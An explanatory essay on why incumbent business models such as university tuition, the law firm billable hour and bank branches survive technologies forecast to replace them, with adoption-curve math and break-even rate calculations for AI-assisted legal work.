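# Why incumbent business models outlast technologies predicted to kill them

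## What counts as a business model outlasting a technology

New technologies often prompt forecasts that an established business model will soon die, and the model often survives. In 1993 the novelist Michael Crichton predicted that the mass media, including the New York Times and the commercial television networks, would probably be gone within ten years. Nearly ten years later, the press critic Jack Shafer observed in Slate's *Who You Calling Mediasaurus?* that the Times had survived.

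*Michael Crichton, Vindicated* (Shafer, 2008) later returned to the same forecast and found it on target, although the Times was still publishing. Both columns can be right, because decline is a matter of degree and "did it die?" can be answered either way. A newspaper can keep printing under its old name after many of its readers and advertisers have left. A trade can also lose half its customers and earn more than before.

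A *business model* here means how a firm or trade gets paid, that is, who pays, for what unit, at what price, and under what rules. Management writers usually mean something wider. Teece (2010), in *Business Models, Business Strategy and Innovation*, includes the whole design by which a firm delivers value to customers, gets them to pay and turns the payments into profit, and concedes that the idea has no established place in economic theory. The narrow sense is easier to check because an invoice usually shows it. In one of Teece's examples, makers of jet engines sell the engine fairly cheaply and earn their money on parts and service over the following decades.

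The *incumbent* is the established firm, trade or way of charging that people expect a new technology to replace. An *entrant* is a new firm that uses the technology to compete with the incumbent. An *obsolescence forecast* is a prediction, ideally with a date, that the incumbent will disappear or become insignificant. It matters which kind of incumbent the forecaster means, because a firm can outlive its way of charging. Teece recounts that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley survived the 2008 financial crisis by becoming regulated commercial banks and abandoning the model that American investment banks had relied on for almost twenty years. New technology had little to do with that change.

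### Capability, adoption and displacement

Forecasts that a technology will kill a business usually start from the technology's *capability*, meaning what it can do when someone uses it well. Two more steps, *adoption* and *displacement*, come before the business ends. Adoption is use of the technology by anyone, including the incumbent. Displacement is the loss of the incumbent's customers, revenue or way of charging to something else.

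A new technology sometimes replaces an old business model quickly. Until the 1870s, railroads carried live cattle from the Midwest to the East Coast, where local butchers slaughtered them. Gustavus Swift slaughtered the cattle in the Midwest and sent the beef east in refrigerated cars, and by Teece's account this soon displaced the old network of shippers and butchers. Even so, Swift had to build a chain of refrigerated warehouses and win over customers who distrusted meat from cattle killed days earlier.

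With artificial intelligence, the time between the steps varies a good deal by trade. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan places products, early adoption and adaptation after capabilities, and stresses the big gap between AI models and useful products. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas health-care AI systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

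Adoption also deepens when existing customers use a technology more. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on OpenAI's own records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its workplace product. The amount of text the product generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025. Counting only new customers would miss about half of the growth.

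Universities show that a technology can be widely adopted without displacing incumbents. In 2012 several ventures began to offer massive open online courses (MOOCs), free to anyone with an internet connection. Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford researcher who founded Udacity, one of these ventures, imagined that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. Hack Education (2013) quotes this vision but does not share it.

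Online courses could teach, and more students took them over time. Levin's *Online Learning & the Transformation of Global Higher Education* (2024) cites an MIT study in which people taking an online physics course learned more than students in traditional lecture courses but less than students in courses with interactive teaching. Levin is not a disinterested source, since he ran Coursera, a MOOC company, after leaving the presidency of Yale. Campus Technology's *1 in 10 Students Enrolled Exclusively in Online Courses* (2014) reports that 25.8 percent of American post-secondary students took at least one course online in fall 2012. The newsletter On EdTech gives 36 percent for 2019 and 54 percent for fall 2024, after the Covid surge had partly receded.

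Universities' way of charging barely changed after massive open online courses (MOOCs) arrived. American colleges and universities still enrolled 19.6 million students in fall 2024, according to On EdTech's analysis of federal data. Most online degree programs already charged about as much as campus programs in 2012, Levin writes, and it was the MOOC companies that changed their business. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) tracked six years of records from Harvard's and MIT's free courses. It found that 52 percent of the people who registered never opened the course materials, and that 12 percent of the 1.1 million newcomers in the peak year took another course the next year. By late 2018 every major MOOC provider had entered the older business of helping universities sell online master's degrees, such as a $22,000 MBA from Illinois. These degrees cost a half or a quarter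 of the usual price of an online professional degree, but students still paid tuition to a university for a degree. *The MOOC Pivot* concludes that new classroom technologies are "domesticated by existing cultures and systems."

Levin has a more positive view of the same decade. Coursera had 118 million registered learners by the end of 2022, about four-fifths of them outside North America, and Levin considers it a revolution to reach so many people who are not enrolled anywhere. It may be one, but it took few students away from universities, and Thrun's forecast depended on universities losing students.

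### What a fair test needs

Thrun's forecast runs until the 2060s, so nobody can show that it is wrong yet. A usable forecast names an incumbent, an outcome, a date near enough to check, and a measure that the forecaster cannot change afterwards.

Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor behind the theory of disruptive innovation (in which newcomers start by selling cheap products in neglected parts of a market and then move up), gave several versions of one forecast about universities. In a 2013 talk, he said that maybe half of universities would be in bankruptcy in fifteen years (transcribed in Hill, 2019). The same year, he and his colleague Michael Horn wrote that the bottom 25 percent would disappear or merge within ten to fifteen years. Horn later extended the period to twenty years and proposed counting major restructurings as well.

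Reviewing the forecast for the Christensen Institute, Horn counts 726 closures between the academic years 2013–14 and 2022–23, or 15 percent of the 4,724 institutions that granted degrees at the start. The Cato Institute calculates that at this pace the share would reach 24.6 percent after fifteen years, almost exactly the published forecast but only about half of the spoken one. But 80 percent of the closed institutions were for-profit schools and only four were public, although Horn adds many mergers among public campuses. The counts are also uncertain. The Cato Institute cites one tally of about 145 closures since 2016 and a federal count of 236 in 2018–19 alone, and the gap comes largely from different definitions of a closure. It also doubts that online teaching was the cause, since American colleges have been losing undergraduates since 2010. Horn's numbers may well show that the forecast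 of closures was right, but they are weak evidence that online teaching caused any of them.

Once the forecast is clear, five measures describe what happened to the incumbent. The table applies them to an invented repair trade in which a cheap new gadget takes over the easy jobs. Each job costs the trade $8 before the gadget arrives and $9 afterwards, because only the harder jobs remain. Both figures include a normal living for the owner.

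| Measure | What to ask | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | How many units do customers buy? | 100 jobs | 60 jobs |
| Price | What does one unit cost the customer? | $10 | $15 |
| Revenue | What do customers pay in total? | $1,000 | $900 |
| Rent | What remains above the sellers' full costs? | $200 | $360 |
| Way of charging | Who pays, for what unit, under what rules? | Owner, per job | Owner, per job |

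*Rent* here means income above what a seller needs to stay in business, usually because something protects the seller from competition. An analyst who counted jobs would report that the trade had shrunk by 40 percent, while one who could observe the rent would report an 80 percent gain. The business model has changed only in price. Rent is the hardest of the five to observe because costs are private, so analysts have to infer it from margins or from what people will pay for the right to enter a trade.

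This test applies to law firms, bank branches, taxis, newspapers, real estate agents and radiologists, but the list has too many survivors to show how often incumbents survive in general.

### Four frictions

A *friction* is anything that delays or limits displacement after the technology works. Four kinds come up again and again.

*Regulation* means laws, licenses and professional rules that restrict who may sell a service or how. In most American states, a person who cuts friends' hair well at home may not charge the public for haircuts without a license. Getting one takes months of schooling, even if better clippers make cutting hair easier.

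A *cartel* is a group of sellers who together hold up prices or keep out rivals, through open agreement, shared rules or legal privilege. Suppose the only three bakeries in a remote town agree never to sell a loaf for less than $5. If a new oven then halves the cost of baking, the bakers' income will rise and the price of bread will stay the same. When a trade writes its own licensing rules, those rules can be both regulation and a cartel agreement.

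Customers and firms also face *switching costs*, the money, time, risk and effort of changing supplier or method. Someone who gives up a fifteen-year-old email address has to tell everyone who uses it and change the login on every account that depends on it. A better, free rival service may still not be worth that effort.

A *principal-agent problem* arises when a person acting for someone else has different interests and knows things the other person cannot check. For example, when a landlord buys the refrigerator and the tenant pays the electricity bill, the landlord has reason to choose a cheap model that wastes power. The tenant usually knows little about refrigerators, so cannot easily check a landlord's claim to have bought a good one.

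This last friction shows up in survey data. Davis (2012), in *Evaluating the Slow Adoption of Energy Efficient Investments*, used a 2005 survey of American households in which 24 percent of homeowners and 17 percent of tenants reported having a refrigerator with the government's efficiency label. The gap stayed near seven points after Davis controlled for income, family, climate and electricity prices. Because homeowners might know their appliances better, Davis also looked at front-loading washing machines, which save energy and are easy to recognize. Tenants were still about three points less likely to have one, a large difference when only 8 percent of households with a washer had that kind. Efficient machines were on sale, but they spread more slowly where one person chose the appliance and another paid to run it.

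### The S-shaped adoption curve

Use of a new technology typically grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit, so that a chart of it over time looks like a stretched letter S. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

S(t) = K / (1 + exp(-b(t - m)))

S(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, and exp(x) is the number 2.718… raised to the power x. K is the *ceiling*, the share at which adoption levels off. The *midpoint* m is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling, because at t = m the exponential term is exp(0) = 1 and S = K/2. Growth is fastest at that moment. The *speed* b sets how steep the S-shaped curve is. The ratio of the share reached to the share still to come, S/(K - S), equals exp(b(t - m)), so it grows by the same proportion every year. For that reason *Electricity in international comparison* (2025),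 on the spread of new power sources, recommends plotting this ratio instead of the raw share.

The economist Zvi Griliches made the classic use of the curve in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). He fitted it to the spread of hybrid seed corn across American states and crop districts, reducing local differences to three numbers for each place. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) gives a plainer account and a rule for interpreting b, the speed of adoption. Adoption takes about 4/b years to climb from 12 to 88 percent, or four years when b is 1.0 and eight when it is 0.5.

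Profit helps explain when each region adopted hybrid corn, how fast, and how widely. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first where they expected the most profit. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that share only after 1948. The Southeast was later than its market alone would explain, partly because its research stations contributed late and partly because private seed companies faced obstacles there. Adoption was also faster where hybrids were more profitable. They yielded 15 to 20 percent more almost everywhere, which meant more extra bushels on good land than on poor land. Hybrids eventually reached close to 100 percent of corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where they were profitable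 only on the better or irrigated fields.

Forecasters need to know the ceiling more than any other number, but it is the hardest to estimate. Suppose two technologies each have 2 percent adoption today and a speed of 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 100 percent and the other 40. After two years, adoption is 5.3 and 5.0 percent, too close for most surveys to tell apart. After ten years, it is 75 and 35 percent. Ceilings can also move, as Griliches noted of better hybrids. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) objects to fitting AI with a single curve because each wave of new capabilities raises the limit, so it stacks three curves instead.

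Estimates of how fast a technology spreads depend heavily on what the analyst counts. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) estimates a speed of 0.25 from nine years of surveys asking firms whether they use any AI, and 0.13 from the share of American job advertisements that relate to AI. By Griliches's rule, the climb from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling would take 16 years at the first speed and about 31 at the second. For AI agents, the paper assumes a speed of 0.85, at which the same climb would take less than five years.

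These curves all describe adoption, and a forecaster who uses one to predict displacement is making a further inference. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt. Older kinds of seed had lost their market there, but the farmers who adopted hybrids still sold corn by the bushel.

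## The billable hour in law firms

Most business clients pay law firms for their time. Each lawyer has an hourly rate and records work in six-minute units, noting the client and the task. Once a month the firm multiplies the hours by the rates and sends a bill. The partner in charge may first remove some of the time, for example because a junior lawyer spent twelve hours on a job that should have taken eight, and the client may refuse to pay part of the rest. *Realization* is the share of the recorded time's value, at the agreed rates, that the firm collects.

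Forecasts of the death of the billable hour concern this way of charging, which law firms could give up and still stay rich.

### From fee schedules to time sheets

The six-minute unit dates from 1913. *The billable hour is not dead, but AI is chipping away* (Stashenko, 2026) traces it to Reginald Heber Smith, counsel at the Boston Legal Aid Society, who had lawyers fill in time sheets so that they would work more efficiently.

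Lawyers did not price most legal work by the hour for another forty years. According to the American Bar Association's Commission on Billable Hours (ABA, 2002), they used to review the file at the end of a matter and set a fee based on its difficulty, the result and the value to the client. In the 1950s and 1960s, consultants urged them to record their time, arguing that hourly billing paid better, and most midsize and large firms had switched before 1970.

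Bar associations had also published fee schedules, which worked as cartel agreements. In the preface to the commission's report, the ABA's president, Robert Hirshon, describes hourly billing as partly a response to antitrust worries about those schedules and partly a response to clients who wanted to know what they were paying for. The Supreme Court confirmed the worry in 1975, when it ruled in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* that a compulsory minimum fee schedule was illegal price fixing. The bigger firms had largely abandoned an older way of charging in about twenty years, without a new machine causing the change.

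Once firms billed by the hour, they could earn more by raising rates or by having their lawyers work longer. The hours that firms set as goals in the 1970s and 1980s had become commitments by the 1990s. Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the foreword to the ABA report, estimated that billing 2,100 hours a year meant spending 65 or 70 hours a week in the office.

### Forecasts since 1993

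In 1993, the New York Times described a "sea change" away from hourly billing. TaxProf Blog's *Will AI End the Billable Hour, Finally?* places that article first in a long series of similar claims. Fixed fees had appeared in areas of law where firms were automating their documents, and the chair of the ABA's task force on alternative billing expected advanced technology, which then meant word processing and the personal workstation, to cut deeply into the earnings of lawyers who charged for time.

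TaxProf Blog places the ABA commission of 2002 in a second wave, with the internet as the main threat. The commission argued that new equipment raised a firm's costs and reduced the hours it could bill, while competition kept many firms from raising their rates to make up the difference. But its report states, "No one expects hourly billing to go away," and the members hoped only to encourage other methods where they suited the work.

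Evan Chesler, the presiding partner of the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, attacked the billable hour in Forbes in 2009, during a recession in which many clients were balking at their bills. NYU Law's *Chesler '75 calls for the demise of the billable hour* summarizes the article. Chesler wrote that a lawyer who wins a case early runs out of work, while one who gets stuck in it earns more. He proposed that lawyers and clients agree on a price for a lawsuit, as a contractor and customer do for a kitchen, then review it as the case develops and add a bonus for winning. His advice to the profession did not depend on any technology.

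By the mid-2010s, critics expected "big data" and early AI to remove the routine work that fills junior lawyers' time sheets. The current wave of predictions followed ChatGPT. Rita Gunther McGrath of Columbia Business School wrote in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the billable hour's demise was inevitable because the firms that used AI best would see their revenue collapse. The law firm consultant Bruce MacEwen told Reuters the same month that he could not see how hourly billing would survive generative AI. Michael Grupp argued the opposite in Bloomberg Law, calling the billable hour the most resilient pricing model there is and suggesting that technology might strengthen it.

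The passages that TaxProf Blog quotes from these forecasters contain no dates or measures, so nobody can say that the latest forecasts have failed, though the 1993 forecast has had thirty-three years to come true.

### Rates, hours and revenue

Hourly arrangements still account for 90 percent of legal spending, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). The figure comes from software that companies' legal departments use to handle their lawyers' bills, so it covers business clients but not most people who hire a lawyer for a divorce or an injury. When the ABA commission questioned 126 in-house lawyers about 2001, 54 percent said hourly billing made up more than 80 percent of their outside legal bills. The two measures are too different to establish a trend, but together they show no sign that hourly billing has declined.

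Several of the sources, including Thomson Reuters, 8am and Clio, sell software to lawyers and gain when firms worry about falling behind. Their counts of rates and invoices are fairly trustworthy because they come from firms' and clients' own systems, but their advice and their surveys of what lawyers expect are less so.

In 2025 the average firm among the 184 that Thomson Reuters tracks raised its *worked rates*, the rates it agrees with clients, by 7.3 percent, more than twice the rate of inflation. It billed 1.9 percent more hours, employed 2.9 percent more lawyers and earned 13 percent more profit. Rates rose at nearly every kind of firm, but clients paid slightly less for an average hour than the year before because they moved work from the largest firms to smaller ones that in many cases charged 40 percent less.

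Thomson Reuters expected demand to shrink by the middle of 2026. Instead, revenue rose 12.4 percent and net income rose 17.5 percent in the first half of the year across the Am Law 200, the two hundred American firms with the highest revenue, according to a Wells Fargo survey of large firms reported in *Biglaw Is Riding The AI Boom To A Record First Half* (Rubino, 2026). Much of the work came from AI investment, including data center deals and companies preparing to go public. The survey also found warning signs. Standard rates rose by more than 10 percent, but the rates firms actually realized rose by 7.3 percent, down from 9 percent a year earlier. Uncollected work grew faster than revenue, and payment took 8.5 days longer.

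About seven in ten American firms have adopted AI tools since 2022, Stashenko reports. In Britain, the accounting firm PwC found that two-thirds of the hundred largest firms had used AI and that only 8 percent reported any monetary benefit, according to Rose (2026), in *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms*. American legal jobs reached a record in October 2026, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*.

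The most direct evidence on how law firms charge comes from small firms. 8am, which sells billing and payment software, compared the first halves of 2025 and 2026 at more than 60,000 mostly American firms (Ambrogi 2026, *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*). The share of firms billing only by the hour rose from 46.6 to 47.7 percent, and the share billing only flat fees rose from 9.7 to 10.3 percent. The remaining 42 percent mixed the two and used flat fees for at most a quarter of their invoices. Flat fees fell from 16 to 15 percent of all invoices. These figures show no sign that small firms are abandoning hourly billing, though the comparison spans only one year and counts invoices regardless of size.

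### What saved hours cost a firm

AI threatens hourly income because lawyers may bill only for time they have worked. If AI cuts the work on a brief from ten hours to two, the lawyer may bill for only two. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the rule that legal fees must be reasonable to generative AI. According to Stashenko's summary, a firm may not charge for an AI subscription without the client's consent, may not charge for the time its lawyers spend learning the tools unless the client asked for them, and must tell clients clearly when it is billing them for AI. Switching to flat fees does not fully avoid the rule, because the opinion also warns that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee as before when AI makes the work much faster.

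A firm that wants to keep its revenue must therefore charge more for each remaining hour. Write r for the old hourly rate, h for the hours a task used to take and h' for the hours it takes with AI. The old bill was r × h. The new rate r' has to satisfy r' × h' = r × h, so

r' = r × h / h'

A law firm that bills ten hours at $600 an hour earns $6,000. If AI cuts the work to five hours, the firm must charge $1,200 an hour to earn the same amount, and if AI cuts it to two hours, the firm must charge $3,000. Thomson Reuters doubts that clients would accept even $2,000 an hour for an associate, a salaried lawyer below partner, however much the associate gets done in that hour.

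When AI reduces the hours a job takes, a law firm needs a smaller rate increase to maintain its profit than to maintain its revenue, because it also spends less on pay. Lawyers' pay and the other direct costs of fee earners take about 32 percent of revenue at the average firm, or roughly $200 of a $600 hour. Ten hours at that rate leave $4,000 after these costs. If AI cuts the job to five hours, the firm has the same amount left if it charges $1,000 an hour, provided it employs fewer lawyers or finds them other paid work. If other clients buy all the hours that AI frees, the firm does not need to raise its rate. It then does more work for the same money, and its clients keep the savings.

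Some of the savings cost the firm nothing to begin with. Associates' realization averages 85.6 percent, the lowest of any group of lawyers, and Thomson Reuters suggests that AI can take over the inefficient part of their work without touching the revenue that firms collect. Suppose an associate records 100 hours at $600 and the firm collects $51,360, as if the client had paid for 85.6 hours. If AI removes 14.4 hours that the firm would have written off anyway, the associate records 85.6 hours and the firm still collects $51,360. Only savings beyond that point reduce the bill. With q for the realized share, the break-even rate becomes

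r' = r × q × h / h'

as soon as h' falls below q × h, and it stays at r until then. The table compares the two formulas.

| Share of hours that AI saves | Rate rise that holds revenue | Years to reach it at 7.3% a year | Rate rise if AI removes written-off hours first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.5 | 0% |
| 18% | 22% | 2.8 | 4% |
| 30% | 43% | 5.1 | 22% |
| 50% | 100% | 9.8 | 71% |
| 80% | 400% | 22.8 | 328% |

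The row for 18 percent matters most at present because the hundred largest British firms told PwC that AI could eventually save that share of their chargeable hours. A year earlier, they estimated 16 percent. If rates kept rising at the pace of 2025, American firms would make up for the lost hours in less than three years, or in nearly five if only the part of each rise above inflation counts.

The last column is a best case. Firms fall short of full realization partly because clients negotiate late discounts or fail to pay, and AI prevents neither. AI may also save time evenly across an associate's work instead of cutting the wasted hours first. If clients then keep refusing 14.4 percent of whatever remains, the second column applies. The 8am figures look a little like the best case, although nothing links them to AI. Firms with eleven or more employees recorded slightly fewer hours in the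 first half of 2026 but billed nearly 12 percent more, so the share of recorded time that they invoiced rose from 44 to 49 percent. Hourly rates did not change at three of the four firm sizes that 8am tracks.

Revenue has not collapsed yet because write-offs and ordinary rate rises can hide time savings of 10 or 20 percent for some years. Savings of 80 percent would be too large to hide this way, since keeping revenue level would require a fivefold rate or a great deal of new work.

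### Why clients and firms keep the hour

Clients cannot easily tell what legal work is worth. The ABA commission imagined a company that pays $21,000 for a permit to dispose of waste water. Neither the company nor its lawyers can confidently say the permit was worth $21,000, because its value depends on how long the company will use it, among other things. Hours at least give the two sides something to discuss. The commission observed that a client finds it harder to dispute "we worked six hours on this" than a claim that the work was worth $1,500.

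Hourly billing does not solve the principal-agent problem, because it rewards lawyers for doing too much work. Fixed fees have the opposite problem of rewarding them for doing too little. A corporate client can catch some excess work by reviewing an itemized bill, but it may not learn that a fixed-fee lawyer failed to check a clause until a dispute years later. A client that fears careless work more than an inflated bill therefore has good reason to prefer hourly billing, especially when the stakes are high.

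Hourly billing also puts the risk of a long case on the client. Suppose a lawsuit has an 80 percent chance of settling after 100 hours of work and a 20 percent chance of going to trial and taking 1,000. The expected time is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 280 hours, or $140,000 at $500 an hour. Under hourly billing, the client pays $50,000 if the case settles and $500,000 if it goes to trial. Under a fixed fee of $140,000, the firm would earn $1,400 an hour if the case settled and $140 an hour if it went to trial.

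A firm with many such cases could tolerate the variation in hours. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 360 hours for one case, more than the average of 280. For a hundred unrelated cases it is 3,600 hours on an expected total of 28,000, or about 13 percent. The commission found that firms were in fact willing to take fixed fees when the volume was large but were wary of them for occasional work. Large lawsuits are few and differ from one another, and the companies that bring them can usually absorb a bad outcome more easily than a law partnership can.

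Even a firm that wants to stop billing by the hour has trouble selling an alternative. Law firms complain to Thomson Reuters that clients convert every alternative quote back into hours. Suppose a firm used to spend 50 hours on a contract review at $600 an hour, and now needs 20 hours with AI. It offers a fixed fee of $24,000, a fifth below the old bill. The client's purchasing staff divide by 20 hours, get $1,200, and conclude that the firm has doubled its rate. Accepting would save the client $6,000, but $1,200 an hour looks bad on the comparison sheet. Corporate legal departments, however, told Thomson Reuters that they were waiting for firms to propose something new. The ABA commission described the same standoff in 2002, when in-house lawyers named outside counsel as the biggest obstacle to new billing methods and an experienced outside lawyer blamed general counsel (the heads of companies'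 legal departments) for insisting on hourly rates.

The people who would have to change hourly billing also have reasons to keep it. Law firms set associates annual targets in hours, treat a full time sheet as a sign of ability, and raise rates by seniority across a whole class of associates, which spares partners from judging each one. An associate who finishes early with AI has to find more work to meet the target. Pakistani football factories that paid their cutters by the piece had a similar problem with a new cutting tool. At the client, a mid-level lawyer relies on the outside firm to take on weekend work and hard decisions, and gains little personally by fighting over its bill. Comparing hourly costs could also make legal departments look good, since in 2002 their own lawyers cost between $100 and $175 an hour, against $195 to $250 at large firms.

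Law firms count even their investment in AI in hours. Ropes & Gray, a large American firm, gives junior lawyers 400 hours to learn the tools, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). The $1.1 billion that A&O Shearman has committed to AI is mostly lawyers' time, not cash, according to LawFuel's *A&O Shearman’s $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026).

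American rules on who may own a law firm also slow change. Under the ABA's Model Rule 5.4, which nearly every state follows in some form, lawyers may not share legal fees with non-lawyers or practice in a firm that non-lawyers partly own. Arizona abolished its version in 2021. Where the rule remains, a firm cannot sell shares to investors who would pay for software and cover losses on badly priced fixed fees, and a software company cannot buy a firm and sell legal advice at a flat price. Very rich firms can manage without outside money. Kirkland & Ellis, the first law firm to pass $10 billion in revenue, is putting $500 million into an AI platform, and LawFuel's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet Isn’t About Speed* (2026) presents this as a move against the billable hour. The rule constrains small firms and new entrants more.

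### Britain, routine work and impatient clients

England and Wales have let non-lawyers own law firms since the early 2010s, so they offer a rough test of how much the American rule against it matters. Fixed fees were already common there in 2015, well before generative AI. According to PwC's survey that year, reported in Legal Futures' *Big firms “recognise the threat” of market disruptors*, fixed fees brought in 23 percent of fee income at the 25 largest firms, 32 percent at those ranked 26 to 50 and 38 percent at those ranked 51 to 100.

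Sources disagree about how far the shift has gone since. Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that Clio, a legal software company, surveyed more than 500 legal professionals and announced that fixed fees had become the dominant pricing model. But LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026) reports that most British legal spending is still billed by the hour, with fixed and value-based fees a sizable minority. Both may be right, because a small practice that handles wills and house purchases at fixed prices counts for as much in a survey as a much larger firm, but accounts for far less of total spending.

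PwC forecast in 2025 that there was likely to be "a pronounced shift away from traditional hourly billing," according to City AM's *UK legal sector sees strong growth*. A year later, fees per chargeable hour had risen in every size group of firms, by between 2.6 and 6.6 percent. The average among the ten largest firms was £509, up from £496, after a 10.5 percent jump the year before. Higher fees do not refute the forecast, because firms can sell fewer hours at higher prices, but they do show that hourly work remains a good business in a country that allows outside ownership of law firms. PwC attributes the slow pace of change partly to poor data, poor training and lawyers' attachment to "the familiar comfort of the billable hour." America's rule against outside ownership probably matters less than its critics suppose, or matters mainly in combination with these other obstacles.

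Fixed fees are most common where the work is predictable. In the 8am data they made up 87.7 percent of invoices at firms that handle traffic offenses, 64 percent at immigration firms, and about half at bankruptcy and criminal defense firms. The share was 10 percent at business and corporate firms, 6.7 percent in civil litigation and 2.8 percent in family law. This fits the account of risk given above, since a firm can price a speeding ticket in advance but not a contested divorce. AI might make more legal work predictable by making the cost of a task less variable, but the fixed-fee share at immigration firms fell to 64 percent from 68.4 percent a year earlier.

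Clients can also avoid hourly billing by doing the work themselves. In a 2026 HSBC survey of 100 British firms, 60 percent cited clients bringing work in-house as a source of disruption (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Law firms' billing model faces disruption*). One chief executive described clients who arrive at meetings with AI-written strategies that the lawyer must spend time arguing them out of, and wondered how to charge for that. *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) compares two reports from the United States. Everlaw, another software company, reports that in-house teams are using AI to spend less on outside lawyers, while Clio finds that AI is raising the hours that firms bill. Both can be true if clients take routine work in-house and the work left to firms takes longer.

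If law firms lost work to legal departments, the volume of their work would fall first. Firms might still bill 90 percent of a smaller total by the hour, so a forecaster who watched only the way of charging would miss the decline. Prices have come under pressure before, in the recession that began in 2007. Companies hired lawyers whom the firms had dismissed, and those lawyers knew how firms put their bills together. Annual rate rises fell from 5 or 6 percent to about 2 percent and stayed low for nearly a decade, according to Thomson Reuters. Firms kept billing by the hour, but it paid less well.

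Some large clients now ask for a share of the savings. James Kachel, general counsel of the catering company Compass Group, said in November 2026 that its legal costs on acquisitions had not fallen far enough, although its law firms had invested heavily in AI. Fiona Day of Lloyds Banking Group questioned paying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for a fraction of that. Legal Futures reported both remarks in *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026). The telecommunications company AT&T is already cutting its list of outside firms. These prominent buyers may not be typical. In 2025 surveys cited by Thomson Reuters, more than 80 percent of senior in-house lawyers did not require outside firms to use AI, and most clients did not know whether their firms used it.

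New firms built around AI could put more pressure on incumbents, but the best-documented British one is tiny. *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) reports that it served more than 150 clients in its first six months. Only 30 percent of the hundred largest British firms told PwC they worried about competitors with a different business model, while 68 percent feared that clients would automate work or press for lower rates.

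Lloyds now asks its law firms whether they use AI and how much it saves them. A client that gets an honest answer can calculate the break-even rate and refuse to pay it.

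## Bank branches after cash machines and online banking

Banks earn much of their income by paying little or no interest on most checking and savings accounts and lending or investing the money at closer to the market rate. Depositors seldom notice this charge because it is interest they never receive. Cashing a check at the counter costs the bank money and usually brings in no fee. Banks accept the expense of branches in order to attract and keep deposits.

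Most people who forecast the end of bank branches focused on counter transactions. They expected cash machines, and later websites and phones, to take these over, and the branches to close soon after.

### Forecasts from the 1960s to 2020

Futurists of the 1960s and 1970s believed that cash machines, telephones and computers would greatly reduce the need for bank buildings, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Banking 2000* (1992). Richard Rosenberg, vice chairman of Wells Fargo, predicted that by 2000 consumers would have little reason to visit a branch or even a cash machine. Skinner (2023) quotes this prediction second-hand and dates it to 1980.

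In 1995 the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche forecast that 450,000 American bank jobs would disappear in five years and half of all branches in ten (*Electronic Banking Will Zap Branches*, The Spokesman-Review). The firm's international arm argued that deregulation and large-scale automation would do to banks what they had done to airlines and telephone companies, and wrote that the branch's traditional role "will collapse" (*Deregulation, Automation Will Halve Retail Branches Within Decade*, American Banker). That same year John Reed, chairman of Citicorp, told a conference that banking would become "an application code in a computer."

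Deloitte based part of its case on a 1994 study, which forecast that only 23 percent of consumer transactions would take place in branches by 2000, down from 40 percent in 1993. The same study forecast that the number of branches would fall by just 20 percent. Deloitte expected a similar change in customer behavior but a much larger fall in the number of branches.

American Banker's *50% Fewer Branches?* reported doubts about the forecast at the time. One lawyer thought politics would prevent closures on that scale, because the Community Reinvestment Act presses banks to serve the poorer neighborhoods where they take deposits. Deloitte's Frank Woosley replied that perhaps four or five branches in a network of 400 were sensitive for that reason. The American Bankers Association expected branches to move into grocery stores instead of disappearing.

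In 2011, Brett King, an author about to launch a bank that customers would use by phone, made the best-known forecast of the mobile era in American Banker's *Are We Seeing the Demise of Physical Banking?* The average branch had handled 25 percent fewer transactions a month in 2010 than in 2006. King extended the decline to 2015 and got a 56 percent drop from 2006, which assumes that the same number of transactions disappears every year. Had transactions fallen by the same percentage each year, the drop would have been 48 percent. King inferred from the 56 percent figure that banks would cut teller staff by at least half and close 30 to 50 percent of branches.

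The consulting firm Celent forecast that the number of bank branches would fall by 30 to 40 percent over ten years, according to Retail Banker International. In 2020 the financial technology company Self Financial extrapolated the recent decline to zero, which put the last American branch closure in 2034. 24/7 Wall St.'s *In Just Over a Decade, Every Bank Branch in America Could Disappear* (2020) reported that date but called the reasoning questionable because the trend might not continue. A straight line through the Federal Reserve's branch counts for 2014 and 2024 reaches zero in about 2067.

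| Forecast | What it predicted for American branches | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 1995 | Half gone by 2005 | The number grew |
| King, 2011 | 30 to 50 percent gone, on a trend run to 2015 | Down 6 percent from the 2009 peak by the end of 2015 |
| Celent, 2013 | 30 to 40 percent gone in ten years | Down 19 percent from 2014 to 2024 |
| Self Financial, 2020 | Last one closes in 2034 | More than 70,000 open in 2025 |

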